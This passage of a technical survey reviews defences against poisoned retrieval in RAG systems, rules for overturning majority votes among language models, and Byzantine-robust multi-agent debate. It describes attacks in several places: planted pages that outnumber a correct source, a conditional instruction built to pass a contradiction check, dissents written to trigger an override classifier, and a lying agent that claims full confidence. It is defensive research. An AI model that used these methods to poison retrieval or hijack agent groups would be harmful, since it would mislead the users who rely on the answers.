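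They also describe, but did not test, a potentially more dangerous attack. A document could contain an instruction to give the correct answer if the model sees no other documents, and the false one otherwise. It would pass the contradiction check and take effect when the model reads the selected documents together. The proof doesn't cover this case. RobustRAG avoids this attack because its final step includes no passages.

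None of these papers tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest commercial model in their tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG is GPT-5-mini. A stronger model might need less protection, and would also lose more from reading each passage separately. If it read all ten brewery pages together, it could notice that nine of them share the gazetteer's phrasing and that only the tenth cites a record, which it can't do when it sees one page at a time.

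Many of the test questions are also too easy to show how well a defence uses documents. GPT-4o correctly answered 90% of the questions Wei and colleagues took from Natural Questions without any documents, compared with 82% using ordinary RAG. RealtimeQA is a better test because Llama-2-7B got only 2% right without documents and 61% with them.

### Must sound passages outnumber planted ones?

All three methods filter out a lone correct page by design, as the swap argument predicts. Xiang and colleagues require useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, arguing that otherwise even a human couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone. They don't try to protect questions that fail this condition.

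The argument is sound for the problem it addresses, because an attacker who controls half the passages can copy the style, detail and citations of the honest half.

The historian's case is different because nobody has planted anything. Xiang and colleagues divide passages into useful ones, malicious ones, and harmless ones that contain no relevant information. Nine pages that repeat a misprint without malice don't fit any of these categories. Taken literally, the condition holds, since there is one useful passage and no malicious one, but RobustRAG still answers 1874. In fact, the method works only if passages with the right answer outnumber passages that agree on a wrong one, whoever wrote them and even if they copied one another.

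The condition can fail more easily than "one planted page in ten" suggests. If 26% of search results contain the right answer, ten results include two or three useful pages on average. An attacker would need only three pages to match or outnumber them. A search engine may well keep the attacker's pages out of the top results for popular questions, but that is much less certain for obscure ones, such as the age of a local brewery.

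The comparison with a human reader depends heavily on the reader answering "from the passages alone". A person who read the ten brewery pages could also telephone the county archive. The argument therefore supports a filter that follows the majority when no other evidence is available, but it doesn't justify ending the search for more evidence.

### When rank or weights can save a lone page

The historian can win on rank only if the two sides are otherwise close. In ReliabilityRAG, this happens if only two of the ten pages mention a date and they disagree, or if software has merged the nine copies into one. Each side then has one document, and the higher-ranked one wins.

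Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that would choose the set of documents with the greatest total weight instead of the largest set. With their weights, the historian's page at rank 1 would have a weight of 1, while the other nine pages would total about 5.5. For the first page to outweigh all the others, each page would have to count about half as much as the one above it. The first page alone would then determine the answer, which would benefit an agency that is good at search marketing.

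Whether to trust rank in this way depends on what the ranking measures. Shen and colleagues point out that search engines have worked against manipulation for two decades, while Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Each position is reasonable for some systems. A web search engine may consider a site's reputation, but many RAG systems rank documents only by how closely their text matches the question. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests of this kind, the planted document's average rank was between 1.0 and 1.4, so relying on the top document would usually have meant relying on the planted one.

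ReliabilityRAG's experiments show that the method can use a reliable ranking, but they don't show whether real rankings are reliable. The researchers reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance, and they chose the planted document's position themselves. A local historian's page could easily rank below nine popular websites, and its low rank would then add to the majority's advantage.

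Weights based on each source's checked record would be more useful. Shen and colleagues note that their method accepts any reliability score, and that RobustRAG could add up the weights of the pages behind a keyword instead of counting them. With log-odds weights, an excellent record could then be enough for the historian to win. Certificates would have to require a lead larger than the total weight an attacker could control, because a planted page could add more than one vote.

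### Using separate answers as search queries

Wei and colleagues' own defence, ShieldRAG, uses the separate answers to find more evidence. It first discards documents whose wording overlaps unusually little or much with the question. The model then answers from each remaining document. A second search, which excludes the documents that produced these candidate answers, looks for evidence about each one. The model extracts well-supported information from the new documents and combines it with knowledge from its training to write the final answer.

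In the brewery example, this method searches separately for 1847 even though only one page supports it. That search might find the archive's online catalogue, which lists the licence. The other three methods don't run a separate search for a claim that only one source supports.

With five planted documents per question, drawn from a mixture of three attacks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 77% of Natural Questions correctly using ShieldRAG and 30% using ordinary RAG. ShieldRAG's accuracy fell to 60% when the model produced a single candidate answer from all the documents together instead of answering from each one separately. An attacker who knew the wording filter and rewrote the documents to pass it raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%.

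The second search can also find planted documents. When each question in Natural Questions had five, the search found planted documents for 58% of the questions. The agency could likewise publish a few supporting pages for it to find. Removing the step that uses the model's memory lowered accuracy from 77% to 68% in these tests, but in the brewery case that memory probably supports 1874.

ShieldRAG also leaves the historian's page out of the final evidence, because that page produced one of the candidates. If the archive has put nothing online, the second search may return only more copies of the misprint, and the model will again answer 1874. The model can give the correct date only if another document supports it or the model learned it in training.

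## Rules for overturning a majority answer

An override rule starts from the majority answer, but replaces it when some further signal favours the dissent.

Almost all the evidence on such rules comes from votes among repeated answers from one model, or among answers from several models, on questions with an answer key. The models were given no conflicting documents, and nobody tried to plant a false answer. The results show how well a rule can detect a majority's unintentional mistakes, but not how often an attacker could exploit the rule.

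### How probable the dissent has to be

Let q be the probability that the dissent is right, given everything the system knows, and suppose that one of the two answers must be right. If the system accepts the dissent, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q. Call the cost of that mistake, a hijack, L_h. If the system keeps the majority answer, it makes a mistake with probability q, and the cost is that of a missed correction, L_m. Accepting the dissent has the lower expected cost when

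(1 − q) · L_h < q · L_m

which rearranges to

q > L_h / (L_h + L_m)

With equal costs, the dissent has to be more likely right than wrong.

Suppose nine pages give a drug's dose as 20 mg, but according to a tenth, the regulator has cut it to 10 mg. Taking too much is five times as harmful as taking too little. Missing a correction would lead to an overdose, so L_m is 5, L_h is 1, and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. If the nine pages are independent and each is right 60% of the time, and the tenth is right 90% of the time, the tenth has a 19% chance of being right here. This is above the threshold, so the system should give the lower dose even though the tenth page is probably wrong.

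If the tenth page instead reports that the regulator has raised the dose to 40 mg, the harms of the two possible errors are swapped and the threshold becomes 5/6, or about 83%. Even a dissenter that is 99% accurate falls short, because its probability of being right in this disagreement is only 72%.

The same threshold applies to a rule's record over many cases. An override is a rescue if it corrects an error and a regression if it introduces one. If a regression does as much harm as a hijack, a rule with R rescues and D regressions does more good than harm when R · L_m > D · L_h, or equivalently, when the share of rescues, R / (R + D), exceeds L_h / (L_h + L_m).

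### Shared mistakes among models

Majorities of language models are wrong more often than the jury theorem predicts for independent voters, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

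Shared errors may not explain that whole gap, since an equal vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. The paper adds that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

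*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation directly. Nine models judged 1,000 items, and the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of sources gives

9 / (1 + 0.391 × 8) = 2.18

so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

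Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Models' choices can also be correlated when there are no facts to draw on. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues made models choose A, B, C or D in response to strings of 32 random characters. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation of up to 0.35.

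Different models can still check one another to some extent. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a large Qwen model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and solutions were accepted based on agreement across different models. On every benchmark, this did better than taking the Qwen model's most frequent answer, with the largest gain from 36.7% to 56.7%. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. This is compatible with the other findings, because two models can share many mistakes but still fewer than repeated answers from a single model.

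### Minority Sentinel

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to decide when a minority answer should override the majority. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks, first alone and then over two rounds in which they read one another's reasoning. They ended split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

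This is one of the few direct measurements of how often lone dissenters are right, although it concerns agents rather than web pages. The share who were right ranged from 14.0% on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA. If wrongly overriding the majority is as bad as wrongly following it, the majority is therefore the better default on all six benchmarks, and overriding it requires evidence specific to the question.

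The classifier gets that evidence from 22 features of each discussion:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, including whether the minority kept its position, how often each side introduced new arguments and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates the reasoning without seeing the correct answer. It notes, for example, whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic.

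LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The system overrides the vote if the probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each benchmark. It made 39 correct and 9 wrong overrides, a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same discussions and picked a side itself, it made 70 correct and 94 wrong overrides, a net loss of 1.37 percentage points.

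The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The table shows each rule's net benefit over the 1,754 questions, counting the harm from one wrong override as 1.

| Rule | Correct / wrong overrides | Equal costs | Missed correction 3 times as costly | 5 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 / 9 | +30 | +108 | +186 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 / 94 | −24 | +116 | +256 |
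| Always side with the minority | 175 / 511 | −336 | +14 | +364 |

The classifier would do better in the last two columns if the researchers lowered its thresholds to suit the penalties there. A judge that lowers overall accuracy can still be worth using when missed corrections do serious harm.

He and colleagues attribute the judge's poor result to blind spots that language models share. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison with the classifier is uneven. The researchers used the correct answers to help tune the classifier's thresholds, whereas the judge had no threshold to tune. The judge also overrode the vote 164 times, compared with 48 for the classifier. Its choices were still better than chance, since 42.7% of its overrides were correct and random choices would have been correct 25.5% of the time.

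Tuning also inflates the classifier's measured gain, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise the gain on the same predictions they then scored. A threshold high enough to prevent all overrides gives a gain of zero, so the best threshold will hardly ever show a loss, and the positive result on all six benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper acknowledges the risk of overfitting. A single threshold for all the benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points.

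If wrongly overturning the majority is as bad as wrongly keeping it, a reliable probability would call for a threshold of 0.5. The chosen thresholds lay between 0.60 and 0.94, and a single threshold produced a gain only at 0.61 or above. The classifier evidently overstated the minority's chances, so an operator couldn't use its output directly in the cost formula.

The classifier worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its overrides were correct. There, a dissenter can point to a particular mistake in the majority's arithmetic. Seven of the nine wrong overrides came from science and technology questions that depend more on knowledge.

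### Where rescues come from

A rule that chooses among existing answers can't correct a wrong vote if none of the answers is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens on 150 competition mathematics questions. They took a majority vote over 16 responses from each of three open-weight models, and the vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect rule would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

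Other methods produce new answers. Ma and Zhang gathered eight further attempts on each question and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. With N cases, R rescues and D regressions, accuracy changes by

ΔA = (R − D) / N

Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another don't change this figure. Reporting R and D separately matters because two rules with similar gains can do very different amounts of harm.

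The eight attempts came from one of three sources. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the vote, and never changed it when seven or eight of the attempts had to agree. When the original vote was wrong, the new attempts mostly disagreed with each other or repeated the mistake.

Programs did better. The model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and the researchers ran them. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The looser rule would therefore be preferable only if a missed correction were about three times as bad as a regression. With a sample of 150 questions, the stricter rule's true rate could still be near one regression per 100 cases.

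Running the programs seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, one of the three models, the researchers either ran the model's programs or had it predict their output. Execution raised accuracy by 3.3 points through overrides on five distinct questions, while the predicted outputs led to no overrides. Running a program keeps its arithmetic independent of the model's predicted answer, though the program can still solve the wrong problem.

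The last option was to get the eight attempts from a different model (a helper). Helpers less accurate than the original model caused more regressions than rescues when five or six attempts had to agree. Their net changes ranged from −1.19 to +0.52 points across the four settings, and none was clearly different from zero.

More accurate helpers produced up to 9.04 rescues per 100 cases, but they also made the original vote unnecessary. The weakest model scored 69.6% alone. Overrides by the strongest model, Qwen3-30B, raised this by 14 points, to just under the 84.2% that Qwen3-30B scored alone. An override rule should therefore have to beat both the best available source and the vote it corrects.

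Requiring more agreement reduced the number of overrides without reliably making them better. For the more accurate helpers, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% with seven matching attempts to 54% when all eight matched. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that unanimity makes an override safe.

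### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, illustrate their rule, which picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted, by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues put illustrative numbers on it. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of everyone to say the same. The other 20% say no, and expect 80% to say yes because they know that Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "yes" is

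0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes, which is less than predicted. "No" gets 20%, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no."

The rule is based on a model with two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say yes, and in the world where it is, 90% do. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote all fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is therefore below the average prediction in the first world, where the rule picks "no", and above it in the second, where the rule picks "yes". Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and stated confidence aren't enough to determine the correct answer, by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers.

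When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

Language models benefit much less. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if models err independently and do at least as well as chance, the rule gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than a plain vote does. Suppose many models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Two of them agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so each model expects 68% of the others to share its answer. On average, the right answer gets 80% of the votes, and its predicted share is

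0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% = 60.8%

Its lead over the prediction is 19.2 points. Plain voting in effect compares the 80% with an even split, which gives a lead of 30 points.

A smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean more errors. In this example, the surprisingly popular answer is also always the majority answer. The rule does worse when models differ in accuracy. Ai and colleagues describe two models that are always right and two that guess. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two accurate models predict each other perfectly, so their agreement is unsurprising, and the rule picks the wrong answer. It is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a vote that breaks ties at random.

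The rule has had mixed results on real questions. Ai and colleagues compared it with voting in 16 combinations of four models. It was less accurate than voting in all 16 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but more accurate in 15 on UltraFeedback, where models pick the better of two responses. On a third set, about whether mothers in India would listen to recorded health messages, it was more accurate in 4.

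These experiments don't fully test the original idea, because the researchers didn't ask the models for predictions. They estimated the predictions from how often the models had agreed across the whole dataset, after shuffling the answer options. The rule works for people because their predictions reflect details specific to each question, such as Philadelphia's fame, which these estimates can't include.

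Studies that did ask for predictions are no more encouraging. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain. Doing the opposite of the rule gave 80% accuracy on 35 expert-level questions but did no better than chance on their other question sets. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items, and the rule was about one point less accurate than a plain vote. The rule did lower the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so it may be more useful for deciding how sure to be than for choosing an answer.

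The rule works only when a minority gives the correct answer and also predicts that the others will get it wrong. Models with similar training data rarely meet this condition. Ai and colleagues got better results by estimating each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the models and weighting its vote accordingly. On MMLU questions where at least two of four strong models chose the same wrong option, this raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

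### Learning to combine solutions

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. It can adopt one of the eight, or correct a mistake and reach an answer that none of them contains. They rewarded the model during training whenever its final answer was correct.

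On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, AggLM scored 50.0% when given eight solutions from a model of the same size. A majority vote scored 45.9%, and AggLM without its special training scored 44.9%. Having a separate model score the solutions and pick the best gave about 40%, so a poor selector can do worse than a majority vote.

The mix of training examples affected accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on problems the majority got wrong, the model scored 46.1% on AIME25. Training on all the problems, most of which the majority got right, gave 46.7%. Accuracy rose to around 49% to 50% when they included only a moderate number of the easier problems that the majority got right. The mix probably teaches the model how far to trust a majority in general, much like an assumption about how often dissenters are correct.

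AggLM improved on majority voting most when the leading answer had few votes, and roughly matched it when the leading answer had many. This kind of training has therefore shown the least benefit when the split is as lopsided as nine to one.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes AgentAuditor, a method that judges solutions only where they diverge, since both sides agree on many steps of a long solution. It splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, forming a tree that branches where the solutions differ. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses a branch.

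The researchers also trained the auditor on forks where the correct branch was known, including some where that branch had little support, so that it wouldn't learn to choose a branch just because it was popular. AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks.

Its results on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, show both errors separately:

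| Method | Right when only a minority was right | Right when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 6.7% | 89.6% |
| Language model solves the problem again | 34.7% | 76.9% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% |

Whether each method improves on voting depends on these rates and on s, the share of cases in which only the minority is right, leaving out cases in which no agent is right. If overturning a correct majority is as bad as keeping a wrong one when the minority is right, AgentAuditor improves on voting when 0.654 · s exceeds 0.027 · (1 − s), or when s is above about 4%. The judge improves on voting only when s is above 61%. The second column may include problems on which all the agents agreed, where an override is hardly possible, so the regression rate on disputed problems could be higher than 2.7%.

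The experiments used small models, and the paper notes that the method can't help if all the solutions share the same mistake. The method would also have little to examine in the brewery example. The tree for ten pages that only state a date would fork immediately, and the auditor would have to choose between a bare "1874" and a page that mentions a licence.

### What an attacker would do

Minority Sentinel's overrides had an 81% success rate with dissenters who weren't trying to pass its test. The classifier found the pattern that triggers an override in 39 of the 175 correct minorities (22%) and 9 of the 511 others (1.8%). By Bayes' rule, the pattern multiplied the odds that the minority was right by nearly 13.

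An attacker who knows the rule can make wrong dissenters show the pattern much more often, because its features are easy to write. They include keeping to one's position, introducing new arguments and pointing out an error in the majority's reasoning. If every wrong dissenter showed the pattern, only 39 of 550 dissents with it (7%) would be right, and an override would be far less likely to be right than siding with a minority at random. Even 30 successful planted dissents in 1,754 questions would make the classifier useless by canceling its entire net gain. Some honest agents already fooled it by accident. In six of its nine wrong overrides, the mistaken minority was as persistent, apparently independent or confident as a correct one.

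Under the surprisingly popular rule, the agency could make its date win by predicting that few pages would agree with it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions, but an agency that earns more from a false date would forgo the payment. Web pages don't include numerical predictions, so a RAG system would have to infer them from the text. The agency could easily write "The date 1874 is a common error", which implies that most other pages will disagree.

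Agreement among further attempts protects a system only if the attacker can't supply those attempts. If the eight attempts were eight more web pages, the agency could publish six of them. Executed programs are harder to influence, because a persuasive page can't change the result of a calculation, although it can supply false figures to calculate with. For the brewery, the closest equivalent would be a rule that accepts 1847 only after the archive itself confirms the licence. The agency could still learn that rule, but it would have to get a false record into the archive to exploit it.

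## Debate among agents that hold different documents

In most of the override experiments, the agents had the same information and differed only in what they concluded from it. MADAM-RAG (multi-agent debate for ambiguity and misinformation in RAG), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each agent a different document and lets the agents revise their answers after they learn what the others concluded. RobustRAG also has a model answer from each passage separately, but it then reduces the answers to keywords and counts them, so the historian's licence is lost before the last step. In MADAM-RAG, an agent's reasons can reach the last step along with its answer.

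### How MADAM-RAG works

With the ten brewery pages, the method would work as follows:

1. Each page goes to its own agent. All ten agents are copies of one language model.
2. Each agent answers the question from its page alone, without knowing what the other pages contain.
3. An aggregator, also a language model, reads the ten responses and writes an answer with an explanation.
4. Each agent reads this answer and explanation together with its own page, then keeps or changes its response.
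5. The aggregator summarises the new responses. The process repeats until no agent changes its response or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, and the aggregator's latest answer is the final one.

In symbols, the response of agent i in round t is

rᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(q, dᵢ, y(t−1), e(t−1))

where Lᵢ is the agent, q is the question, dᵢ is the agent's document, and y and e are the aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round. In the first round, the agent has only q and dᵢ.

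This is only loosely a debate, since the agents respond to a summary rather than directly to one another. Wang and colleagues allowed up to three rounds, which for ten pages means up to 33 calls to a language model, compared with one for ordinary RAG.

A lone dissenting document is more likely to be considered when each agent reads only one document. A model that reads all ten pages together may overlook one, or favour a date because it appears often or comes first. Here one agent reads only the historian's page, so its first response will almost certainly be 1847, probably with a mention of the licence. As in RobustRAG, each page produces only one response, however often it repeats its date.

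Giving each document its own agent doesn't guarantee that the aggregator will weigh them fairly. The aggregator reads nine responses for 1874 and one for 1847 in a single context, so repetition and position can again influence its answer. MADAM-RAG also doesn't limit the influence of a single response, so it has no equivalent of RobustRAG's certificate. If the agent with the advertising agency's page reports that 1874 is "a common error", the aggregator may accept this and pass it on to the other nine agents.

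### Uneven support and planted errors

Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to combine problems that earlier datasets had mostly tested one at a time. It has 500 ambiguous queries, each with one to three valid answers. Each valid answer has one to three supporting documents, so one answer may have three times as many as another. The researchers then added up to two retrieved documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. The average query has about 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

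The scoring is strict. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the planted ones.

The researchers also used two older datasets. AmbigDocs has ambiguous questions without planted errors. In the part of FaithEval they used, each question has one right answer and the documents contradict each other, so it is the closest of the three datasets to the brewery example.

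| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, all documents together | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, all documents together | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents together | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

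MADAM-RAG scores highest in every comparison, but its lead on RAMDocs is small, at nine of the 500 queries for Llama. Its gains on FaithEval are large, partly because models score so poorly when they read contradictory documents together. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% there with no documents, ten points more than with all of them in one context.

About two thirds of Llama's gain on FaithEval came from separate reading and a good summary, before any agent had reconsidered its answer. Accuracy was 37.8% after one round, 10.5 points above ordinary RAG, and two more rounds added 5.3 points.

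The aggregator made answers on RAMDocs more precise but tended to omit slightly more of the valid answers. Wang and colleagues argue that including a falsehood can do more harm than omitting a correct answer. In effect, they prefer to prevent hijacks even if that means more missed corrections, which would be the wrong preference for a page about a withdrawn drug.

Two further tests each ran 200 queries on Llama. In the first, each query had two valid answers and no false documents. One answer had a single supporting document, and the other had one to three. As the support became more uneven, accuracy with a shared context fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the less common answer. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less. In the second test, two valid answers had one document each, and the researchers added one to three documents that all gave the same false answer. Accuracy with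 a shared context fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher for every number of false documents.

Neither test reproduces the historian's position. In the first, the lone document doesn't contradict the others, since both answers are valid. In the second, the false documents contain a swapped name but no argument for it, so an agent can say little to defend it. The agency's page does contain an argument, so the agent holding it would have as much to say as the agent holding the historian's page.

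MADAM-RAG also depends on each agent reading its document correctly. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the approach to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. On documents written to a template, its method did better than single calls to a model, but a simple set of rules scored perfectly, so the documents were too regular to be a good test. When the researchers made the documents read more naturally, their method did worse than the single calls. A version with privileged information about the documents still scored perfectly, which suggests that the agents' reading was the weak point.

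### Seven agents, six of them faulty

The agents described so far all tried to report their documents honestly. An agent can also be faulty, either because it makes mistakes or because someone else controls it. In the Byzantine generals problem, seven generals who exchange unsigned messages can tolerate at most two traitors, and some researchers have asked whether language models can do better.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, connected seven agents in chains, stars, trees and other networks, and made between one and six of them malicious. Conventional agents, which passed on fixed answers, failed once more than two or three were malicious. Groups of language models still answered 70% to 90% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly with six malicious agents. On questions testing whether a request is safe to answer, the figure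 ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the network.

The mathematics result is much less surprising given that the malicious agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent, GPT-4o-mini. They received the same helpful instructions as the honest agent, and nobody told them to lie. The researchers also used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones.

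Even so, the weak model often got the mathematics right. With six malicious agents, between 63% and 71% of all first answers were correct. If the honest agent was always right, the malicious ones were right at least 57% of the time, so a plain vote before the debate would often have produced the correct answer. Correct answers survived mostly because the "malicious" agents were trying to help.

### Voting by confidence

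In the same study, Zheng and colleagues designed a voting rule that can let a real minority win. Each agent has a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then gives each answer r the score

score(r) = (total confidence of the agents that give r) / (number of agents that give r)

and picks the answer with the highest score. The number of supporters only breaks ties. If nine agents gave 1874 with a confidence of 0.90 and one gave 1847 with 0.95, the system would answer 1847. Log-odds weights add up the evidence from all nine, but an average treats nine supporters much like one.

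This rule also worked in a harder test than the first. The test used one Llama 3.1 agent and six copies of the weaker Llama 3 on ten mathematics questions, and only about one in seven of the agents' first answers was right. A small classifier, trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, measured confidence. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven eventually answered all ten questions correctly.

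A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can often find it by working through the problem again, and its internal activity may contain signs of the mistake. The ten brewery agents can't check the disputed opening date in either way. Each can be certain, and correct, that its page gives a particular date, but that certainty is not evidence of when the brewery opened.

An attacker can also claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues, who count honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine, tested the rule with four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar that always reported a confidence of 1.0. The strong agents' accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%.

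Better models didn't help, because the same rule required them to adopt the most confident answer. Four copies of GPT-5.6-sol each solved every problem in a competition set when working alone, but they were right on only 10% after exchanging answers with three lying agents under this rule.

### Trimming what each agent hears

The method that Lee and colleagues propose ignores what agents claim about themselves. In each round, every agent:

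- scores its neighbours' answers and its own,
- drops up to F of the neighbours that score below its own answer, starting with the lowest,
- revises its answer using the rest.

F is the largest number of faulty neighbours the designer allows for. The method resembles a trimmed mean, except that each agent trims only from the bottom, removing the answers it judges worst. The network also needs enough connections for information to spread from some agent to all the others after trimming. To ensure this, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

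With F = 3, the strong agents' final accuracy was between 77% and 80% on the problems where confidence voting had severely reduced it. The four copies of GPT-5.6-sol stayed at 93%. Running seven agents for six rounds takes 91 model calls per question.

The method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps is at least as good, by that agent's own scoring, as the worst answer from a reliable agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may score correct neighbours low and stay wrong. In the brewery example, this could happen to all nine agents whose page gives 1874. Each would probably give 1847 the lowest score and drop it, even with F = 1. The tests always included more strong agents than liars, so they don't show how a lone correct agent would fare.

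*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) separates the agents that answer from those that judge. Evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and the system takes the geometric median of their scores, so a dishonest minority of evaluators has limited influence. The system picks the highest-scoring answer, however many agents gave it, which is more promising for a lone answer. But one criterion is whether the answer contradicts established facts, and an evaluator that learned the gazetteer's misprint in training would give 1847 a lower score.

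### Groups that fail to agree

These systems all have a rule that can produce an answer while the agents still disagree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents can settle on an answer by themselves. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, with no number better than any other, and the group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers.

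Two small Qwen3 models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without any malicious agents. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Warning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Adding one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones made agreement rarer still. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups hardly ever settled on an invalid number. Berdoz and colleagues instructed the malicious agents to prevent agreement, so a timeout counted as a success for them. The single liar that led strong agents to wrong answers had a different goal, so the two results need not contradict each other. The advertising agency wants everybody to agree on 1847, and the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker who wants a particular answer would succeed. MADAM-RAG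 avoids a stalemate in any case, because its aggregator answers after the last round whether or not the agents agree.

### Can argument expose an unsupported claim?

Proponents of debate hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some of the better evidence for this. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

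The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when they heard only the solution's author, and they rejected about as many right ones. A critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and judges tended to report its objections without checking them. Rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one good objection.

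A critic of the brewery pages could object that none of the nine cites a record, and a judge could confirm this by reading them. But the judge would have only the critic's word that the licence exists.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) found large gains from debate on puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. Teams of three agents solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debating and 69% afterwards. A stronger model could break ties, which may have inflated the second figure, but individual agents also improved, from 35% to 77%.

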